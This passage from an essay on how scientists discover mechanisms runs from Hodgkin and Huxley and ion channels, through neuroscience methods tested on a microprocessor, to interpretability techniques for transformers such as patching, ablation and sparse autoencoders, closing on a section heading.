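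In a passage that Craver quotes, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively imagined. They thought that very different equations would probably have predicted the nerve impulse equally well. For example, they could have described the sodium current with one variable, but they used two because that made the curves easier to fit. An earlier idea of theirs, in which carriers moved the ions across the membrane, had already failed to match the measurements. Hodgkin later recalled that electrical data alone could only narrow down the general class of system.

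Craver compares the particles to the circles within circles that Ptolemy used to predict the movements of the planets. He cites the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who pointed out that a table of conductance values would have worked as well as the formulas for *n*, *m* and *h*. A table would give the same pulse without suggesting any particles.

Hodgkin and Huxley did have good evidence that sodium and potassium ions carried the currents and that changes in the membrane let the ions through, but they did not know how the membrane changed. On Craver's scale, they had a sketch of the actual mechanism, and the particles were a how-possibly model for filling its largest gap.

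### Finding the channels

In the 1960s Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille began to fill that gap with more definite guesses. They supposed that ions pass through water-filled pores made of protein, that sodium and potassium have different pores, and that each pore has a gate. Biologists now call these pores ion channels. Many of their colleagues thought it was too early for such claims. Hille remembered that at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word implied nothing about mechanism. In 1969 Kenneth Cole, a senior figure in the field, wrote to Hille that he worried Hille was pushing some of his arguments "pretty far".

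The caution was reasonable while the only evidence was measurements of current. But Hille and Armstrong's guesses could be tested in ways that *n*, *m* and *h* could not. If there are separate pores, it should be possible to block one kind and leave the other open. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks sodium channels and prevents the action potential. Researchers later recorded the current through single channels, isolated the proteins, worked out their amino acid sequences, altered chosen parts of them, and examined their structure with X-rays.

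Craver argues that a part belongs in a how-actually model when researchers can detect it by independent methods, use it to change other things, find it under normal conditions, and show that it matters to the phenomenon. Channels meet all of these conditions. The results of so many techniques agreed that it became hard to think of any other explanation for all of them, though no single experiment supported channels as the acid bath experiment had supported Mitchell's hypothesis.

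Some features of Hodgkin and Huxley's equation resemble features of the channels, but Craver calls this "merely fortuitous" and adds that the fit isn't perfect. This may give the equation too little credit, since it was based on careful measurements and the delay that *n*⁴ describes is a real property of the channels. Still, nobody could have worked out the number of moving parts in a channel from the exponent, and Hodgkin and Huxley were right not to try.

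Sodium channels also produce a tiny current of their own, because some of the charges built into the protein move slightly as the channel opens. Researchers can measure this movement as a "gating charge". It apparently does nothing for the nerve cell, and a model can reproduce the nerve impulse without it. But anyone who proposes a mechanism for opening the channel has to explain where the gating charge comes from and why it has the size it does.

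## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

Biochemists believed in Neuberg's pathway for about twenty years before a better one replaced it. To learn sooner whether she can trust her methods, a researcher can try them on a system whose mechanism she already knows. She sets that knowledge aside, applies the methods as usual, and compares her conclusions with the known mechanism. If the methods don't reveal how an engineered machine works, she should be careful about what she concludes from them about a brain.

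### Shooting at radios

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined a test of this kind for his own field. According to *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), his biologists would get many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged components went with which faults. A 2010 blog summary of the essay adds that they would sort the components by appearance and smash radios to see which parts ended up near each other.

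Lazebnik thought that someone understands a radio when they can fix a broken one, and that these biologists couldn't. A radio can fail because a tunable component is set wrong, even when every part is present and intact. An engineer's description of the radio would help because it gives quantities. Lazebnik says, in a passage quoted in a 2006 blog post, that such a description includes a capacitor's capacity but not necessarily its colour, shape or size.

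### A chip that runs three games

Lazebnik's test was a thought experiment, but Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a real test on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing in hot acid, photographed the chip under a microscope, and traced its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and all their connections. Programmers could use this map to simulate the chip well enough to run old video games.

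Engineers understand the chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding circuit consists of smaller circuits that add single binary digits. These are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would bring them closer to a description like this.

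They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing. To imitate lesions, they forced each transistor, one at a time, to stay switched on and checked whether the chip still drew the game's first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
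| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which engineers designed years before anyone wrote Donkey Kong. A transistor may stop only one game because that game needs a circuit in its first moments that the others don't. If one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a double dissociation, and a researcher might report that she has found a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording doubt that such a finding would generalise to other games.

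Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors' activity, counting each switch from off to on as a spike. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as physiologists plot a cell's firing against a feature of a stimulus. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they chose as examples weren't directly involved in setting it. The switching and the brightness probably both varied with the stage of the game.

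In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, yet a model based on independent transistors badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms that resembled those of brains, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When they summarised all the transistors' activity with six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and one matched the signal for reading or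 writing memory. Both signals are real, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip adds.

The complete wiring diagram was enough to reproduce everything the chip does, but the researchers would still have had to work out from it what the circuits were for. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type.

### Was it a fair test?

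Jonas and Kording grant that brains are noisier and slower than a chip and do far more in parallel, and that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of part and no randomness, and an experimenter can access all of it.

That is a good reply about noise and size, but the chip is harder to analyse in one respect. The processor is a general-purpose machine, and Donkey Kong differs from Space Invaders in its program, which comes on a cartridge, so the part that is special to Donkey Kong isn't in the processor. Animals don't load their skills this way, so a brain region could be specialised for a skill in a way that no transistor is. Another difference, raised in Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is that nobody knows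 whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's.

The study proves that tuning curves, rhythms and selective lesions can appear in a system where the usual interpretation of them is wrong. This doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains, but a neuroscientist who relies on them needs a further reason to think her case is different.

The games were also a poor choice of behaviour. Starting any of them uses much of the chip, so comparing them can hardly isolate an operation such as addition. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation, but say that neuroscientists can't isolate single operations either. Neuroscientists do try, though, by comparing tasks that differ in one respect. The measure was also crude, because a chip that drew the first picture and then got every score wrong would have counted as unharmed.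 Some of the 1,565 "unnecessary" transistors may therefore matter a great deal.

Finally, Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis to guide their search. They concede that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. An investigator who suspected binary addition would expect the chip to carry digits. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so an adder writes 0 and carries 1 to the next column. If she breaks the connection that passes on the carried 1, 1 + 1 should come out as 0, while 1 + 0 should still be 1. That result would be good evidence for an adder, whereas a game that won't start is consistent with almost any hypothesis about the chip.

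Jonas and Kording doubt that neuroscientists can count on guessing the right model of a brain, because there are so many possible ones. They may be right, but the most damaging objection to their general conclusion is that they tested the analytic strategy without the synthetic one. The lesions might have been far more useful combined with a guess about the operations.

### Why building is easier

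The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg thought that inventing a mechanism is much easier than discovering one. In *Vehicles* (1984) he described imaginary machines that are simple enough to build. One has two light sensors at the front, each driving a wheel that turns faster in brighter light. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, a light on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle swings right, away from the light. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the vehicle turns towards the light. Someone who saw only the behaviour might say that the first version was afraid of light and the second was attacking it.

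Braitenberg called this difference in difficulty the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" (explained in *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page about a simulation of the machines). He also warned that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity (quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors*, 2015).

People could already have made this mistake with real machines. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering* describes the Tortoises, robots that William Grey Walter began building in 1948 with just two radio valves, two motors, a light sensor and a touch sensor. A Tortoise wandered in dim light, approached moderate light and veered away from bright light. It also carried a lamp, so in front of a mirror it was drawn to its own reflection and jigged about. Grey Walter remarked that if an animal did this, people might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness,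 but that conclusion would be wrong for the Tortoise, which was only responding to the light of its own lamp.

According to Braitenberg's law, analysing a mechanism takes more effort than inventing one, partly because the inventor needs only a possible mechanism, while the analyst has to find the actual one. Two wires are enough to make a vehicle flee from light, but a beetle that flees from light may do it in some other way.

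### Programs turned into weights

Building a mechanism is easier than discovering one, so computer scientists build a mechanism into a neural network, then check whether a discovery method can find it. They mostly work with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters. Its attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each position. All these components read from and add to a list of numbers that serves as the network's working memory.

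*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights without training. One of its programs computes the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. Given the letters *x*, *a*, *c*, *x*, an MLP block marks each *x* with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A researcher testing a discovery method on this network knows exactly which components the method should find and what they do.

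But compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own place in the memory. Trained networks seem to store more variables than they have places for, so the variables overlap. Researchers call this superposition. To make their networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained them to work with a smaller memory. The letter-counting network did its task about as well with 6 numbers per position as with the original 14.

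They were surprised by the result for a program that sorts numbers. For each number, the program counts how many of the others are smaller and uses that count as the number's new position. For 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 3 goes last and 1 goes first. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly. Training had also rewarded it for matching the original network's output at every layer, but the average similarity stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. The original had a separate slot for each possible position, while the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single number.

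The program no longer described the compressed network exactly, so the network was no longer a reliable test case. It is also a clear example of training that preserves a behaviour but changes how the network produces it. Lindner's team could find the difference because, unlike Sternberg, they could look inside the system they were studying.

### Circuits with an answer key

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a better way to make realistic networks with known circuits. They assign each step of a program to a component of a new transformer, then train the transformer to react as the program would when they patch in activations from another input.

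Suppose the program triples a number and adds 2, so that it turns 1 into 5 and 4 into 14. The researchers run the network on 1, but replace the activations of the tripling component with those recorded on 4. If they did the same to the program, it would add 2 to 12 and give 14, so they train the network to give 14 too. They also replace the activations of components outside the circuit, and train the network to still output 5. In networks trained without this last step, components outside the circuit often affected the output.

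The collection has 86 of these networks. Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 of them. Each method ranks the network's components or connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

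ACDC, a method that intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did significantly better than three of the others. The exception was a method that estimates the effects of such interventions from gradients at several points between two inputs. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found little difference between ACDC and one of the three methods it beat here, but the difference was clear on systems whose workings were known.

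But the planted circuits may not be a perfect answer key. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of patching them, some components outside the circuits affected the answers. They say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", or that setting components to zero is an unreliable test. The training may explain the result, because it penalises outside components if patching them changes the answer, but not if they always add the same amount. Setting such a component to zero would remove that amount. The component would be permissive, like Nif in the finches.

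### Results from 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one network with a planted circuit and four ordinary language models. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The ordinary models have no known correct circuit to compare against, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when they patch everything outside the proposed circuit. If the whole model favours "Mary" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3, and a model with everything patched by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4.

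The best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which components they could switch off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that researchers did well in a later contest on the same benchmark by combining several methods or by filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

High faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under these conditions, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete or that no other circuit would work as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that on the task with Mary and John, different combinations of methods and measures find different sets of attention heads, and none finds the whole circuit that researchers have described.

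Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, went back to planted circuits, where they could score the answers. They trained a second network on examples of planted circuits to recognise them in networks it hadn't seen, instead of searching each network from scratch. On 16 new cases, its median AUROC was 0.946, and the middle half of its scores ran from 0.841 to 0.980. A different method, which they fitted to each case separately, had a median of 0.950. Both were competitive with the older methods, including ACDC.

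A method can score 0.95 and still make many errors when the circuit is small. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and only 50 are in the circuit. With a score of about 0.95, a cut-off might include 90 per cent of the circuit's connections and 10 per cent of the others. The researcher would then have 45 correct connections and 95 wrong ones.

### From planted circuits to learned ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results in the largest language models. Lindner and colleagues similarly call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar". They are mostly right, but a method can also fail because of the way researchers planted the circuit. Gupta's team found that their networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the team had trained the networks until they made no errors. That could explain why a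 simpler gradient method did badly on these networks, and the method might do better on an ordinary one.

Success on a benchmark shows that a method can find one small algorithm in a small network when each step has its own component. A language model performs many tasks with the same components, and its learned operations may be spread across them. Benchmarks also leave out programs that are hard to build into a network. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs, and only 8 passed their check. If the mechanisms that networks learn are more like the 22 that failed, the published scores overstate how well the methods would work on them.

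A planted circuit also guarantees that there is a right answer to find. A learned behaviour has no such guarantee, because it might depend on several overlapping circuits or on most of the network. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so researchers can't check directly whether success on planted circuits carries over to real transformers.

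Most of these scores also measure only localisation. A method could get a perfect score on the letter-counting network by identifying the right MLP block and attention head and the connections between them. But the researcher using it might still not know that the head was calculating an average.

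## Intervening on parts of trained neural networks

An ordinary trained network has no planted circuit, so researchers have to find out what its parts do by interfering with them, much as physiologists do with brains. They have far better access than physiologists, because they can set any activation to any value and rerun the same input, changing nothing else. They also know the extent of each lesion, which researchers had to guess for four decades in H.M.'s case. But they can still make several of the errors that biologists made with lesions and electrodes.

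### What to put in place of a part

To ablate part of a network, a researcher runs the network on some input and overwrites that part's output before later layers use it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with the part's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with the part's output on another, randomly chosen input.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result. Suppose a part outputs 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and each unit of output adds one point to the network's score for the word "are". Plural and singular sentences are equally common. On a plural sentence, zero ablation lowers the score by 6 points and mean ablation lowers it by 1. Resampling lowers it by 2 if the other sentence is singular and leaves it unchanged if the other sentence is plural, so the average drop is also 1.

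Zero ablation has the largest effect because it also removes the 5 points that the part adds on average, which have nothing to do with number. The same problem may explain why some components outside the planted circuits seemed to matter when Gupta's team set them to zero.

Mean ablation and resampling agree here because the score rises linearly with the part's output. They can disagree when the average is a value that no real sentence produces. For example, a later part may work normally when it receives 4 or 6 but never have received a 5. Resampling avoids this problem, but a value taken from one sentence may still be inconsistent with the other activations, which come from a different sentence. Resampling is also noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, this removed the ablated layer's own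 contribution to the answer, but the effect varied a lot between replacements.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with famous landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the output of one component, such as an attention head.
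2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's output with the recorded one.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

Patching is more specific than ablation. Destroying a component that handles grammar might also stop the model from answering "Rome", but it wouldn't make the model answer "Paris". Patching is close to testing whether changing a part can change which answer comes out, which is the test that distinguishes the cells that retrieve words from the heart.

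Researchers usually measure the shift in the model's scores, since a patch can affect them without changing the top answer. Suppose the model scores "Rome" 4 points above "Paris" on the Colosseum sentence and 4 points below it on the Eiffel Tower sentence, a difference of 8. If patching one head cuts the lead of "Rome" on the Colosseum sentence from 4 points to 2, the head accounts for a quarter of the difference.

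A researcher learns nothing from patching too much at once. In an ordinary transformer, everything after a given layer depends on that layer's output, so replacing the output at every word always produces the full shift in the model's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) illustrate this in *Whose Effect Is It?* with two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. When they patched an early layer at only one of those words, the answer moved about half as far as when they patched the whole layer, because the other word still came from the original review.

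The choice of input pair also limits what patching can find. Both landmark sentences call for a location, so a component that detects this should produce the same output on both. Swapping that output will then have no effect, even if the component is essential to the answer. Brain imaging has the same problem when researchers subtract the activity recorded during one task from that recorded during another, which removes whatever the tasks share.

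### Later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues tested ablation on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. They also measured its total effect, which is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating one layer should also disturb the later layers that use its output.

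For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed. Ablating the attention heads in layer 18, for example, made the heads in layer 20 contribute more than usual. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so a layer that directly adds 10 points would seem to add only about 3.

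The finches in the Nif experiments needed hours to recover, so an experimenter who tested them quickly could observe the deficit. The language model compensated within a single run, with all its weights unchanged, so testing quickly doesn't help. A researcher can instead isolate a layer's direct effect by holding all the later activations at their values from the intact run. The researcher also needs to measure the total effect, because holding those activations fixed hides any effect the layer has through other layers. In this model, the early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

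McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part responsible for an answer is the layer that produces it in the intact network or the parts that take over when that layer is ablated. To explain the intact network, it has to be the layer. The parts that take over are only a possible mechanism of the intact network, though they may be the actual mechanism of the damaged one.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of text the models were trained on, whereas earlier studies had used narrow tasks. They again found compensation, but it was generally incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the loss. Part of it came from small sets of neurons, and part from LayerNorm, a routine step that rescales the numbers in the model's working memory.

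Rescaling can look like repair. Suppose, as a simplification, that the memory holds two numbers, 3 for the answer and 4 for everything else, and the model divides both by their overall size, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The answer's rescaled value is then 0.6. If a researcher ablates a head that had added 1 to each number, 2 and 3 remain. Dividing by the old size would reduce the answer's value to 0.4, but the overall size has shrunk to about 3.6, so the value is about 0.55. Rescaling has offset most of the drop, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

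Nobody has explained why networks compensate for damage that never happens in ordinary use. Researchers had suspected dropout, which switches off random units during training, but McGrath's team found the same compensation in a model trained without it.

### Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

If researchers have found the layer that stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact by editing that layer. A method called causal tracing, a relative of activation patching, is supposed to find the layer. The model GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the name of the building reduced this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, restoring those layers has recovered half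 of what was lost.

ROME is an editing method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, such as placing a Spanish university in Sweden. Its designers used averages from causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where editing works for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already got right, and edited each one at several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the greatest possible increase, so an edit that raised it from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5.

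Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual target, were slightly less successful when tracing had located more of the fact there, with a correlation of −0.13. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

ROME alone may not be a fair test, because it works too well. Its average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation between facts for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, leaving much more to explain. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, when the editing task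 used the same noisy input as the tracing.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing may still correctly identify where the model stores the fact, but successful editing isn't good evidence that it does. An edit can show that a layer is able to determine the answer even if that layer normally plays no part in it, just as Delgado's current could stop a bull without reaching a centre for aggression.

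### Patching a single direction

The parts in these experiments were mostly whole layers and attention heads. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that neurons, attention heads and weights often don't correspond to meaningful functions. For example, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. If a network spreads information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural across two units, a direction can combine their activations.

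Researchers can find a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a candidate direction until patching along it changes the network's answer in the desired way. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a search can find a direction that changes the answer even though the network doesn't normally use that direction.

For example, suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for both, but later layers do use it, and increasing it would shift them towards "Paris". A researcher runs the network on the Colosseum sentence and patches in values from the Eiffel Tower run.

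| What she patches | Units afterwards | Shift towards "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1, 0 | 0 |
| Both units | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Only the direction (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, −1) | 0, −1 | −1 |

Patching both units doesn't change the output, as it should, because the network never used them to tell the landmarks apart. To patch only along (1, 1), she measures each run's position in that direction, which is 0.71 for the Eiffel Tower and −0.71 for the Colosseum. She then moves the Colosseum activations along the direction by the difference, 1.41, which adds 1 to each unit and gives 0 and 1. The patch has used the first unit's difference between the landmarks to change the second unit, which is connected to the output. Makelov's team call the second unit's direction dormant, because it could change the answer but doesn't vary between the two inputs.

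They found this in real models too. In the task with Mary and John, for example, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer played a negligible role. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, by activating a dormant pathway there, which may explain what Hase and colleagues found.

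In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that people would find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated their directions.

The definition is hard to settle because the table also fits a second description, in which two directions in the two units, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both carry the landmark and their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues knew this, but thought the second description implausible in general, since almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair. They didn't reject the method altogether. In the same task, they found a direction in the model's working memory that did seem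 to carry the positions of the names, and they supported this with further experiments on how the model used it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz have since proposed a control that researchers can apply without settling that dispute. They compare the effect of patching a single direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that, as long as the changes are small, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the table, 1 and −1 add up to 0. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if patching the rest of the state has an opposing effect.

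This is common. On the movie reviews, a direction DAS found just before a small model's output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review did. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Inside networks, DAS directions had effects even at some places where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Much of the excess arose because DAS's training kept rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, its effect just before the output came close to that target across fourteen models.

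Researchers should therefore not treat a direction's unusual strength as extra evidence. But a direction can pass this control and still be the wrong one. A direction trained to match the effect of the whole state will tend to match it whether or not the network uses that direction.

### Features that look meaningful

DAS finds a direction for one chosen variable. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for thousands of directions at once, without anyone saying what they should stand for. It approximates the list of activations **x** at some point in the model as a sum of directions **d**:

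**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each term is a feature, and *z* is how active it is. Researchers train the autoencoder to approximate **x** closely while keeping nearly all the *z* values at zero. For a model whose working memory has 2,304 numbers per token, they might use 73,728 features and allow about 160 to be active at a time. They hope each feature will stand for one thing, since a neuron often stands for several.

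To interpret a feature found by an autoencoder, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, have a language model describe what they share, and test whether the description predicts when the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained autoencoders on the randomized networks. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores for the randomized networks overlapped with those for the trained one.

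They also ran a control in which every word got a fresh random code each time it appeared, and the descriptions did little better than chance. This suggests that the meaningful-looking features arise because a network with random weights still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In one fully randomised network, a feature was active on "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville", and the language model described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

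The trained networks differed in a way the scores didn't measure. In their later layers, features tended to respond to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. Features in the random networks mostly responded to only one word or a few. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something the network learned, not that they find nothing in trained networks.

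Another check is to train the same autoencoder twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features across the two autoencoders to be as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its two features closely matched in both what activated them and their direction. Only 42 per cent were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

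Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its nearest partner in the other autoencoder was an entirely different feature. On average, though, features that reappeared more often were easier to describe. An older type of autoencoder gave much more consistent features between runs, and earlier studies using it with fewer features had found that runs shared over 90 per cent of them.

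*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the disagreement is less damaging than it looks. Most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions comes from the features that reappear, and each unstable feature contributes little by itself. The unstable features also reflect something reproducible, because different autoencoders can divide the same small group of dimensions along different directions. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map without sharing a direction, if one uses north and east and the other uses north-east and north-west. A researcher could then have good evidence for the group of dimensions but none for the individual features.

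### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known directions. They made each example by adding together about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, at varying strengths. When all the directions were equally common, one leading type of autoencoder reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another type found 99.9 per cent of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably true of language, the second type found 43 per cent and the other three types tested found between 7 and 9 per cent. All four reproduced 71 per cent of the variation, so that figure could not show which had found the most directions.

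They then returned to real language models and restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they fixed at random what would activate each feature. In a third, "soft" version, the directions could move only within a set distance of their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders came close to normal ones on the standard tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, on how well descriptions fitted the features, and 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out concepts such as sentiment. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing, in which swapping features should make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

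The soft version came closest to normal autoencoders on editing, but it was only partly random, because its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a 37-degree turn leaves a lot of room to learn. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal ones. In one comparison, fixing the directions or the triggers also cut the share of variation reproduced from 0.85 to about 0.6.

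The standard test looks weakest when it measures how well an autoencoder picks out concepts. An autoencoder with completely fixed random directions could match a normal one, and in one comparison both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, one is likely to track sentiment by chance. Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing any new autoencoder with these baselines, and say that their results are a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against autoencoders.

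Neurons and autoencoder features are both ways of dividing up activations, but the operations that compute the activations are in the weights. Some researchers therefore divide up the weights. They write them as a sum of simpler pieces and look for pieces such that only a few matter for any one input. This is closer to what a mechanism requires, because each piece would be an operation the network performs. But a weight of 5 can be split into 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, so researchers have to add a preference for simple pieces to get a single answer. They would still need to check whether a second run gives the same pieces, and whether a network with random weights gives equally convincing ones.

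Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change a network. They think it is a mistake to look for one true decomposition. Biologists, for example, describe a nerve cell as firing in one context and as opening its ion channels in another, and both descriptions are correct. This view of decomposition is sensible for descriptions at different levels, which can both be true because one explains the other. But when two autoencoders divide the same activations into different features, neither set explains the other. A researcher has no good reason to treat either set as the network's working parts unless someone shows that both pick out the same group of dimensions, as Gerasimov's team did for many unstable features.

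## Algorithms proposed for small trained networks

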